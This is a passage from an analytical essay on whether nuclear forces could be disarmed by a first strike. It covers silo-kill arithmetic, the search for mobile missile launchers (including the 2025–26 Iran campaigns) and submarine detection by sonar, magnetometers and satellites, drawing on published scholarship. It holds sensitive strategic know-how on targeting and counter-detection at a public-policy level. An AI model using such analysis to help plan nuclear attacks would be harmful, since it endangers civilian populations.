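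Wirtz also considered the consequences of such an attack even if it worked. An older study of a "limited" American strike on Soviet nuclear forces, with 4,108 warheads, had estimated 25 to 54 million people killed or injured, and he expected casualties in the 2006 scenario to be near the low end. If Russia managed to fire 100 one-megaton warheads at American cities, between 25 and 66 million Americans could die. A successful attack would also use up nearly the whole American strategic arsenal, leaving the United States exposed to other nuclear powers until it rebuilt. This problem is worse now because American ballistic missiles carry less than half the number of weapons used in the 2006 scenario. To repeat the attack, planners would have to draw on bombers and stored warheads, or rely on better accuracy to destroy the same targets with fewer weapons.

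### Fewer misses, and less fallout

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) moved from one scenario to the general trend. According to a review by the Prague security scholar Ludvik (*Article Review 88*, 2017), Lieber and Press calculated that about a quarter of American ICBM warheads in 1985 would have exploded too far from a silo to destroy it, as would virtually all submarine-launched warheads. For current weapons, they put the number of misses at zero. The formula never gives exactly zero, but the difference hardly matters when the lethal radius is large enough relative to the median miss distance.

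Eliminating misses also removes an old obstacle to using several warheads on one silo. Cold War planners worried about "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. A near miss was the worst case, because it left the silo intact and the air above it dangerous to later warheads. If each warhead either destroys the silo or fails without exploding, a second warhead is needed only when the first has caused no explosion that could interfere with it. The second and third warheads in the table then add almost as much as the arithmetic implies, provided that their failures are independent.

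Retargeting reduces the number of warheads the attacker needs. If the attacker can see that a missile has failed at launch, it can assign that missile's target to a spare instead of sending two warheads to every silo from the start. With a 10 per cent failure rate, covering 200 silos would take about 222 warheads on average instead of 400. This works only for failures the attacker sees in time. If a warhead reaches its silo but fails to explode, the attacker may not find out until the missile inside has been launched.

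Accuracy can also reduce the number of people an attack kills. Cutting the median miss distance to a third lets an attacker reduce the yield 27-fold with the same chance of destroying the silo, so an 11-kiloton warhead could replace a 300-kiloton one. Most of the fallout from a strike on silos comes from soil that the fireball sweeps up. A lower-yield warhead makes a smaller fireball, so it can explode closer to the ground without the fireball touching it. Lieber and Press argue that accurate low-yield weapons could explode high enough to avoid this contact and still destroy hardened targets. Ludvik thinks this makes a first strike much more attractive, especially in a crisis.

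Such an attack is easier to imagine against a small arsenal than a large one. The least powerful American nuclear weapon (about 300 tons of TNT) is a bomb that aircraft must deliver, which is slow if the victim can launch its missiles within minutes. The US Navy has some low-yield missile warheads, but too few for hundreds of silos. Lieber and Press want more weapons that combine accuracy, flexible yield and prompt delivery, which suggests that they also think the US has too few. Low fallout would spare people in the country under attack, but it wouldn't protect the attacker's own cities from any weapons that survived.

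Conventional weapons would cause less damage still. Ludvik notes that governments considering a strike on a rival's nuclear weapons have historically preferred conventional weapons, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* projects that silos will become more vulnerable to precise conventional attack. Lieber and Press are more cautious because the largest American conventional bomb has the explosive power of only 3 to 5 tons of TNT and must hit a silo directly to destroy it. Even the 300-ton nuclear weapon has a lethal radius roughly four times as large.

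### What the critics leave standing

The strongest objections to the 2017 article concern weapons that rely on concealment. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), a letter printed with a response from Lieber and Press, Snyder and Pelopidas argue that the article gives no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Lieber and Press had noted that better listening equipment and data processing helped the United States track Soviet submarines during the Cold War, and inferred that further advances would also help. Snyder and Pelopidas reply that this inference assumes its conclusion and ignores physical limits. A proper assessment would start from the greatest distance at which an enemy could detect an American submarine, which the article doesn't estimate.

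A narrower claim by Lieber and Press survives this. In their Belfer Center brief, they argue that no delivery system is inherently secure, citing periods when the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, but they also expect the most powerful countries to be able to keep survivable forces. The Soviet record is good evidence that no system is inherently secure, though it can't show that today's American submarines are in danger. Ludvik, who is otherwise sympathetic, likewise finds the argument partly speculative because current data are secret.

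Ludvik has a similar reservation about mobile missiles. The article maps how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could cover. The result is impressive, but according to a footnote in the article, it doesn't carry over to countries as large as Russia or China. Ludvik also points out that it has always been doubtful whether small nuclear arsenals could survive an attack, and that fear of conventional war, allies, norms and geography all helped keep stronger states from striking them.

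None of these critics disputes that accurate warheads can destroy silos, and AI could do little to improve such attacks. Commercial satellites can already photograph silo fields, and once a warhead's lethal radius is three times its median miss distance, perfect guidance would add only 0.2 percentage points to the kill probability. AI might help engineers find defects shared by their missiles, but it can't help a warhead destroy a missile that has already left its silo. A victim that launches on warning can empty its silos during an ICBM's half-hour flight. To prevent that, an attacker would have to hit the silos sooner, blind the warning system or stop the order to fire.

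Mobile launchers and submarines move, so an attacker must locate them before the formula can apply. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of locating each of ten launchers, it has only a 35 per cent chance of destroying them all, even with warheads that never fail.

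## Finding mobile missiles on land

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it through gaps in coverage, pass its location to a weapon, and strike before the launcher drives away. The launcher survives if any step fails, so an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step would destroy a launcher only 77 per cent of the time. If it attacked all of China's roughly 135 mobile ICBM launchers, about 30 would survive on average.

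### How quickly a location goes out of date

A launcher driving at 60 km/h covers 10 km in ten minutes. If nobody observes it during that time, it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 km, which is about 314 square km. After 30 minutes unobserved, the area to search is nine times as large, about 2,830 square km, because it grows with the square of the time.

Roads and terrain reduce the area to search. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, used a Chinese average of 0.17 km of standard road per square km. At that density, the smaller circle contains about 53 km of road and the larger one about 480 km. Heavy launchers can't use all of these roads. The political scientists Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, note that the Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, which ruled out many roads and most off-road driving. Li estimated that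 China's DF-31 weighs only about 56 tonnes with its launcher, just within the limit for standard roads, and suspected that its designers had given up range and explosive yield to keep the weight down.

A nuclear attacker doesn't need to know a launcher's exact location, because a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher nearly 3 km away. Li calculated how many such warheads it would take to cover every road a DF-31 could reach during the 14-minute flight of a submarine-launched missile.

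| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed, average road density | Warheads needed, dense road network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Li assumed that China would have 20 of these launchers, that the United States would know where each one was when it attacked, and that the launchers would keep moving while the American warheads were in flight. Even at 80 warheads per launcher, the attack would take 1,600, and American submarines then carried 1,632 of the relevant type. Li concluded that movement alone could not save a force that small.

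China's force is now much larger. Covering 135 launchers moving at 40 km/h would take 1,080 to 2,160 warheads. The United States has about 1,370 on all its ballistic missiles and would need some of those for China's silos. If the launchers moved at only 20 km/h, 270 to 540 warheads would be enough. The attack is therefore feasible against slow launchers that were located recently, but not against faster ones or launchers that nobody has observed for half an hour.

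Passing on a new location also takes time. Long and Green cite a 1988 US Air Force analysis that found better procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. The air force later installed equipment to speed up retargeting. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain that US nuclear missiles cannot be retargeted in flight because the United States has not equipped them to receive new instructions after launch, for fear that an enemy could interfere with them or even divert the warhead.

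### What each kind of sensor contributes

Optical satellites produce the clearest pictures, so they are good for identifying a launcher, but they need daylight and a mostly clear sky. Over land, these conditions hold about 30 per cent of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Using hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that a satellite could have photographed all four at the same time during less than 1 per cent of the year.

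The time between satellite visits also limits tracking. In 2024 the company Planet had 21 satellites that could together photograph a given place about six times a day at half-metre resolution, and it planned to increase this to as many as 30 times a day. Even 30 evenly spaced visits would leave 48 minutes between pictures, by which time a launcher travelling at 60 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 7,200 square km.

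Radar works at night and through cloud. In imaging mode, a radar satellite combines echoes from many points along its path into one sharp picture, which works best for stationary objects. In moving-target mode, it detects vehicles by the Doppler shift, the slight change in frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar. If a launcher parks, the satellite can no longer detect it in this mode. The satellite can switch to imaging mode to check the spot, but it can take detailed pictures of only a small area at a time.

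Drones can stay over one area for hours, if they survive. Long and Green describe the RQ-170, a stealthy American drone that flew undetected over Iran and Pakistan, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. They think such drones could follow launchers in countries with weak air defences, and might reach parts of China by flying around the strongest defences.

Ground sensors can be small enough to pass for rocks. They detect the vibration, heat or magnetism of a passing truck and report by satellite in short bursts. Someone has to plant them, and each covers only a short stretch of road. Intelligence agencies can also try to hide a tracking tag on the launcher.

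Signals intelligence, the interception of radio traffic, can cover a whole country. If several satellites pick up the same transmission, analysts can locate its source, but only to within an area several kilometres across. That is not precise enough for a conventional bomb, but a drone can then search the area.

### Keeping track for weeks

An attacker would have to start looking for launchers before the day of the attack, because some will be under cover that day. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* argues that the attacker would have to follow the whole force for days or weeks beforehand, in all weather. Satellite orbits are predictable, so crews can drive during gaps in coverage and hide when a satellite passes over. A launcher can move up to 20 km in each 20-minute gap, so after three gaps it could be anywhere within 60 km of its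 last known position, an area of 11,300 square km. If a satellite passes over between moves and finds nothing, the attacker can rule out the open roads, but not the sheds, tunnels and forests.

Li examined whether a planned American constellation of 21 radar satellites could track a DF-31 launcher driving at 20 km/h. The radar had less than a one in four chance of detecting the launcher on a street with three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road between trees. A launcher driving at right angles to the radar beam would also be invisible to the radar's moving-target mode for 36 to 100 seconds. If this happened at a busy junction, the operators could not tell afterwards which vehicle was the launcher.

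China could also put a metal box over the launcher, with flat sides tilted to deflect the radar beam away from the satellite. Li calculated that reducing the echo to a fifth would increase the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. Reducing it to a fiftieth would increase the number to 200, and reducing it to a thousandth, the theoretical limit, would increase the number to 2,139.

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated how a country would track and target mobile launchers. MacDonald designed satellite constellations, estimated how often they would detect launchers, modelled how the searcher's uncertainty grew between detections, and calculated how many warheads would cover the area where the launchers could be. Tracking a force took 50 or more radar satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, the launchers' owner could defeat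 the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

Small satellites have cut the cost of covering an area with radar by half at most. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran report that a small commercial radar satellite now costs $5 million to $10 million but can survey only about a hundredth as much ground. A hundred of them would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion, while one more large satellite would have cost about $1 billion. The main advantage of small satellites is that hundreds or thousands of them would leave shorter gaps in coverage. SpaceX had more than 5,800 communications satellites in orbit by April 2024, so a constellation of Li's 2,139 is no longer implausible. A rich state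 could probably afford persistent radar coverage if it made this a high enough priority, so the countermeasures matter more than the price.

### The American effort against Soviet launchers

Long and Green object that Li studied only space radar and that the United States has other ways to find launchers. In 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force.

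Much of the programme relied on radio. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply truck and at least one security vehicle, and their crews had reasons to talk to one another and to headquarters. By listening for months, analysts could learn which sites the launchers used. If a crew later reported reaching one of them, the Americans would already have it on a map. Long and Green also cite a Russian officer who wrote, drawing on Western press reports, that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of the rail-mobile SS-24.

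This evidence makes it hard to argue that mobile launchers were untraceable, but it doesn't show how many the United States could have found at once. Censors blacked out the two pages of the NSA history that describe the agency's contribution, and the Russian officer was repeating published claims. The stealth drone meant to watch the launchers continuously never entered service. The goal also fell well short of disarmament. An attack that destroyed 50 to 75 per cent of China's mobile ICBM launchers would leave 34 to 68 of them.

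Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a poor comparison because nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, the Scud crews communicated by landline and courier, and the pilots were using conventional weapons against a threat that did not justify great risks. They doubt that a nuclear force would give up its radios, because crews who depend on couriers receive orders slowly and may be cut off once a war starts. A state that hides its launchers from signals intelligence in this way therefore has weaker control over its own weapons.

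### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can sort images much faster than people can, which matters because a thousand satellites would produce far more pictures than analysts could check before the launchers moved. In 2017 the US military's Project Maven began using algorithms to pick out targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later funded research on finding signs of a North Korean missile launch in satellite pictures.

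Launchers are hard to identify accurately because they are so rare. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a program that wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles could still produce about 100 false targets for every real launcher. They also describe a US Air Force program trained to recognise a missile from a slanting angle. When testers gave it a nearly vertical view of several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved a great deal since that test in 2021, but a better program would not change the ratio of trucks to launchers.

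Combining sources could eliminate most of those false targets. If a second sensor wrongly confirmed only one in a hundred of them, one would remain for each real launcher. Combining sources is central to the case that the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken makes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). He argues that no single sensor will achieve a breakthrough, but that drones, satellites, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and human informants can together observe a launcher repeatedly. AI would direct the sensors, extract the target from their data and pass it to a weapon. The arithmetic supports his argument as long as the sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a good decoy, with the right shape, heat and radio traffic, would fool several of them at once.

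AI can also learn how launchers usually move. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares this to the phone apps that car insurers give customers a discount for using. An insurer can use the phone's location and movements to work out where customers go, how they drive after visiting a pub, and whether a teenager has borrowed the car. Bracken thinks similar methods now make it possible to track and destroy mobile targets that were recently out of reach.

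The insurer's method depends on a working sensor that the driver agreed to install in the car. A missile unit, by contrast, can ban phones, search its vehicles and vary its routes. An intelligence service might still get a device or an informant inside, but that would take successful espionage, repeated for nearly every launcher.

When no sensor is observing a launcher, an algorithm can only estimate its location from its last known position, the road network and its past movements. If crews are predictable, that estimate may be very good. If a crew chooses at random among 50 equally suitable shelters, even the best possible program will pick the right one only 2 per cent of the time. The attacker could hit all 50, but it would have to do this for every launcher it had lost track of.

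### Countermeasures and who pays for them

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. For most ways of finding launchers, it favours the side hiding them.

| Search method | Main countermeasures | Who pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Optical satellites | Netting, tunnels, driving at night or under cloud | The searcher, since darkness and cloud are free |
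| Radar satellites | Jammers, decoys, metal covers, driving in coverage gaps | The searcher, by a wide margin |
| Drones | Air defences | The hider, if its air defences are poor |
| Ground sensors and tags | Patrols, vehicle inspections, changes of route | Unclear |
| Signals intelligence | Landlines, short bursts, false transmissions | The searcher in money, though landlines slow the hider's own command |
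| Machine learning | Realistic decoys, launchers disguised as ordinary trucks | Probably the searcher |

Li's metal box could cost far less than the satellites needed to counter it. Cutting a launcher's radar echo to a fifth would force the searcher to buy 29 more satellites, for about $29 billion at $1 billion each. Even if each box cost $1 million, covering 135 launchers would cost $135 million, less than 1/200 as much.

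Disguise may work better still. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet project to put an ICBM in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same. Nobody could have used satellite pictures to tell it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. They also expect that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each genuine one, using AI to generate the false communications.

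Shooting down satellites is less promising than it used to be. It would work against a few large ones, but a constellation of thousands can keep working after losing some, and its owner can launch dozens of replacements on one rocket. Tunnels hide missiles well, but an attacker can find the entrances in peacetime and later bomb them.

A favourable ratio doesn't guarantee a state will be safe. The United States can outspend North Korea many times over, and countermeasures work only if crews use them properly every day. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable adversary should be able to defeat persistent surveillance, but they are unsure whether its leaders would trust camouflage and deception enough not to build more nuclear weapons.

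### The search for Iran's launchers

The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 are the best recent test of finding mobile missiles on land, although Iran has no nuclear weapons and the attackers used conventional ones. CEPA assesses that Israel's June 2025 campaign was arguably the first air campaign to destroy mobile launchers at scale. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) attributes much of that success to Iran's weak air defences. Iran kept its launchers in underground bases, and Israeli aircraft could wait overhead, hit the launchers as they emerged and bomb the tunnel entrances to trap the rest.

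The United States and Israel began a larger campaign on 28 February 2026 (CSIS, *Epic Fury*, event transcript, 2026). By 11 March the Israeli military believed that about 160 of Iran's 500 launchers were still working (The Algemeiner, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*, 2026). Two days later, The Express Tribune reported that the past week of intensive bombing had hardly changed the number (*Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes*, 2026). At the end of March, Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called eliminating the remaining missiles and launchers "maddeningly difficult".

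Estimates of what was left soon diverged. In April, American intelligence thought about half of the launchers remained, while Israeli officials put the figure at about 25 per cent, excluding those buried underground, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by secretaryrofdefenserock, cites a Washington Post report of a CIA assessment that Iran had kept about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers. Part of the disagreement is about whether a launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance counts as destroyed. But sources in a CNN report carried by KQ2 also said Iranian crews moved after firing, which made them hard to track. As late as November, American officials had low confidence in their estimate that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

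Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that air power failed against Iran even with the help of AI. That conclusion is about the war as a whole, and AI may well have helped the attackers find launchers faster. We can't tell from the figures whether it did, because nobody fought the same campaign without AI.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that recent attacks on strategic forces should worry China, whose mobile launchers are less survivable than policymakers might expect. A nuclear attacker would have some advantages that Israel lacked, including warheads that could destroy launchers whose positions it knew only roughly. But Israeli and American aircraft had weeks to search, and Iranian launchers often revealed their positions by firing, whereas a launcher that did so during a disarming strike would already have retaliated. If applied to China,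 even the Israeli military's figure for 11 March, after twelve days of bombing a country with poor air defences, would leave 43 mobile ICBM launchers.

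## Finding ballistic missile submarines

A submarine is fairly easy to sink once an attacker knows where it is, so a ballistic missile submarine survives almost entirely by staying hidden. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to track every submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes. If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of five submarines at sea, it would destroy all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all five, it would need about a 98 per cent chance against each.

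Like the figures for silos, these assume independent failures. But a new kind of sensor might work against every boat in a fleet or none, so a lot depends on whether such a sensor is physically possible.

### Why navies listen for submarines

Seawater conducts electricity, and conductors absorb radio waves, so a radar beam fades out within centimetres of the surface. Light goes further, but even in very clear water little of it gets below about 200 metres. Low-frequency sound, however, can cross hundreds of kilometres of ocean, and a nuclear submarine always makes some because it uses pumps, turbines and a propeller to turn its reactor's heat into motion.

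Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the sounds a submarine makes. The submarine's crew can't tell that anyone is listening, but the listener learns only the direction of the sound and perhaps a rough distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance as well. But the echo weakens on the way back, so a submarine can detect the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine.

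Passive sonar has a shorter range against quieter submarines. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a boat that emits a hundredth as much sound power can be heard only a tenth as far away. Background noise also shortens the range. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian SSBNs patrol, has recently risen about tenfold every ten years as shipping has increased. By the same rule, each tenfold rise would cut detection ranges to about a third. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is also shrinking acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

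Real detection ranges vary enormously because temperature, depth and the seabed bend or absorb sound. Stefanick cites Chinese naval researchers who estimated how far away American sonar could detect a Chinese submarine near the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap between China's coastal seas and the Pacific.

| Sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
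| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

SSBNs have no need to hurry on patrol, so the column for slow submarines is usually the relevant one.

### Detections and false alarms

Sonar software repeatedly tests whether a sample of sound contains a submarine or only noise, and it raises an alarm when the signal passes a threshold. For the table, I assume that noise follows a bell curve, and that a louder submarine adds five units to the signal and a quieter one adds three. One unit is one standard deviation of the noise.

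| Alarm threshold | False alarms per million tests | Chance of detecting the louder boat | Chance of detecting the quieter boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 32 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 50% | 2% |

Stefanick notes that searching a large area can involve millions of these tests every hour. With a million tests an hour and a threshold of 3, the searcher would have 1,350 false alarms to investigate each hour and would still miss the quieter boat half the time.

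A better algorithm filters out some of the noise, which can make the quieter boat as easy to detect as the louder one. That is a big improvement, but the result still depends on which row of the table one chooses. Longer arrays and longer listening times also help, up to a point. An array has to fit on a platform or trail behind it, and the ocean distorts sound over time and distance, which limits how much a sonar can gain by combining more of it.

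Detecting a submarine once is also much easier than tracking it. Tracking software joins successive detections into a path, and false alarms can line up into convincing paths that no submarine followed. Above a certain density of false alarms, the software loses the real target even with unlimited computing power. Every gap between detections makes tracking harder. A submarine that travels at 10 km/h and goes undetected for a day could be anywhere in an area of about 180,000 square km, roughly the size of Cambodia.

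### How long a search would take

Stefanick considers a hypothetical American search for five Russian or five Chinese SSBNs, which patrol in about 3 million square km of sea. The Americans use ten attack submarines, which are built to hunt other vessels. Stefanick assumes that each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km, with no false alarms. The scenario also assumes that the Americans know which fifth of the area each SSBN is in and that nobody interferes with the search.

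Under these generous assumptions, the ten submarines would need 63 days to cover the whole area once. If the SSBNs stayed still, that would be enough to find them all. But they move, and may wander into water that the Americans have already searched. The chance of finding a given boat is then

chance of detection = 1 - e^(-t/T)

where t is the time spent searching and T is the 63 days. Finding a given boat with 95 per cent probability takes about 180 days, three times as long as a single sweep. Even then the chance of having found all five is only 77 per cent. After 60 days it is about 10 per cent.

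A disarming strike would be harder than this, because the Americans would have to follow each boat they found until they had found the last one. Trailing is difficult with passive sonar, which gives only a direction. To work out the distance, the follower has to move to take bearings from different positions, so it must be able to go faster than the SSBN without being heard.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

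During the Cold War, the US Navy often had some idea where to look for Soviet missile submarines, as Long and Green explain in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to enter the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The deep ocean also has a layer in which sound can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises, and it bends towards the depth where it is slowest, which traps it in the layer.

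The US Navy listened for Soviet submarines with SOSUS, a network of hydrophones on the seabed. SOSUS showed roughly where a submarine was, and an American attack submarine then intercepted it and sometimes followed it for the rest of its patrol. If the Americans lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the boat again. American submarines followed so closely that they collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times in 1970 alone.

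In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from Soviet home waters. It kept them in bastions, areas near its coast that its own ships and aircraft could defend. The water there was too shallow to contain the deep layer that carries sound over long distances. The US Navy responded with ships that towed long hydrophone arrays and with portable listening networks, and it reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said of the Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

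This is the best evidence that a state can track much of a rival's submarine fleet, and the Americans did it without modern AI. But it is one commander's recollection of a capability that nobody used in war. The Americans also had advantages they have since lost. They had 96 attack submarines in 1985 but only 50 by 2022, and Soviet boats were noisy then. An American general told Congress in 2021 that Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and Stefanick infers that its newest SSBNs are not much louder. China's are probably louder, but a retired US naval intelligence officer testified in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the navy to be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began. In 2009 a British and a French SSBN collided in the Atlantic, which suggests that modern boats are hard to detect even with good sonar.

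### AI and passive sonar

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that analysts most often say will expose submarines. He found that only one of them, AI applied to passive sonar, could improve detection, and that the improvement would be incremental. He thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to ballistic missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades.

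In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a seminar at MIT, Sanchez explained why he rejected the rest. He argued that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection. Space-based sensors and lidar, which works like radar but with laser pulses, would need advances far beyond what looks plausible. His estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, which is enough to rule out a method that falls short by a factor of a thousand, but less reliable for one that falls short by a factor of three. His view of AI relies on unclassified research, so navies may have better algorithms than he could assess.

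Neural networks are good at recognising patterns in sound, which sonar operators have always had to do by ear and eye. In Stefanick's reading of the research, networks work best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics and older methods of signal processing. Their performance drops when the signal is weak compared with the noise, and nobody has comprehensively tested how well they perform when the season or location changes. They also have to be trained on examples, and while a navy has plenty of recordings of its own submarines and home waters, it has few of a rival's quietest submarine in mid-ocean.

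Others expect much more from AI. An article in Asia Times predicts that it will make submarine hunting predictive, much as meteorology moved from observing the weather to forecasting it. A second Asia Times article reports a forecast by a researcher named Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also reports Chinese claims that an AI system could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, point out that, besides an algorithm, such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a great deal of data on the sounds of the target vessels.

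Even a gradual improvement could matter in a small sea. If better software doubled the detection range in Stefanick's model from 10 to 20 km, the chance of finding all five boats within 60 days would rise from about 10 per cent to 45 per cent. But American SSBNs patrol an area about ten times as large. For five boats spread over 30 million square km, the same improvement would raise the chance from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 6,000.

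### Active sonar

Active sonar has become more important as submarines have become quieter, since a silent hull still reflects sound. Low frequencies work best over long distances because both seawater and the rubbery anti-sonar coatings on submarines absorb them less. A searcher can also place many silent receivers away from the transmitter, so that the submarine's crew can hear the transmitter but can't tell where the receivers are.

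CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* argues that sensors on underwater drones are making submarines increasingly vulnerable. A crewed vessel that uses active sonar reveals itself to an enemy that may attack it. Using a drone instead puts no sailors at risk, and a swarm can keep operating after losing some of its drones. The Pentagon's research agency sponsored SHARK, an active-sonar drone for detecting submarines.

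The case for searching with drones is stronger in a limited area than in the open ocean, where an SSBN can hear active sonar pulses from far away and leave. Active sonar can also have a short range. Stefanick cites measurements from the Yellow Sea in which a 10 kHz sonar detected objects only 3.5 to 5 km away, depending on the season and the depth of the sonar. Low-frequency systems reach further, but they need large, powerful transmitters, which an enemy can locate and attack.

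### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have used magnetometers to look for this distortion since the Second World War. A magnetometer for the US Navy's submarine-hunting helicopters already relies on quantum effects, according to Coy's MIT thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2025). The manufacturer claims a range of 1.2 km. Even so, news reports often present quantum magnetometers as a breakthrough.

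The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive has only about 2.2 times the range. To reach 10 km, which Coy treats as the upper limit for the near future, the helicopter's magnetometer would have to detect a field almost 600 times weaker. At that level other sources of magnetism mask the submarine. When researchers tested an extremely sensitive airborne sensor against a surface ship and removed as much noise as they could, the remaining random fluctuations were still about a hundred times larger than the weakest field such sensors can measure.

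Coy cites an estimate that monitoring the oceans would take about a million floating sensors, each with a range of 10 km. That looks too high for this purpose, since a million would cover most of the world's oceans. About 100,000 would cover 30 million square km, but they would all have to work at the theoretical limit, survive storms and sabotage, and report without being noticed. A submarine can also reduce its magnetic signature by changing its heading or by using electric coils to cancel part of its field.

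19FortyFive's *China’s Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* (2026) reported Chinese claims about a drone-carried quantum sensor and a system that detects faint magnetic traces in a submarine's wake, but judged both unproven.

### Looking for wakes and hulls from space

A moving submarine stirs the water behind it, and the disturbance can rise and slightly change the waves, currents or temperature at the surface. Radar can't detect a deeply submerged submarine directly, but it can measure the surface. Both superpowers put a lot of effort into detecting submarines this way from the 1970s onwards.

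Radar can detect a submarine's wake in favourable conditions. Stefanick cites a Chinese simulation in which radar could identify a wake, but the chance fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. An SSBN on patrol is usually both slow and deep. A radar sensitive enough to pick up its wake would also pick up many natural patterns and the wakes of ships, and an enemy could add false ones by jamming. Stefanick found no evidence that any radar satellite can reliably detect a slow, deep SSBN with few false alarms. Attack submarines that chase SSBNs through shallow coastal seas are easier to detect because they have to move faster and nearer the surface.

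CSIS's *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* reports that lidar has reached 200 metres below the surface, and Chinese researchers hope to reach 500 metres from a satellite. Stefanick estimates that a satellite searching this way would need a 2-kilowatt laser. In low orbit it would pass over about 7,000 metres of sea every second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times. For comparison, laser weapons start at about 10 kilowatts.

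One such laser is conceivable, but it would scan only a very thin line across the ocean. Even if every SSBN lay broadside to the satellite's path, so that the lines could be 170 metres apart, checking 30 million square km once an hour would take about 7,000 lasers overhead at all times. Cloud would still block them, and it covers 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait on average. Any other object about 10 metres across would set off a false alarm.

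The Guardian described a steady stream of announcements about satellites, quantum sensors and AI, most of them from China and many of them speculative. Horowitz (2026), testifying to a US congressional commission about China's underwater drones and its Transparent Oceans initiative, called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public. China is clearly investing in ocean sensing, but its announcements are weak evidence that it can find American SSBNs. If it could, it would have good reason to keep that secret.

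### Drones that follow submarines

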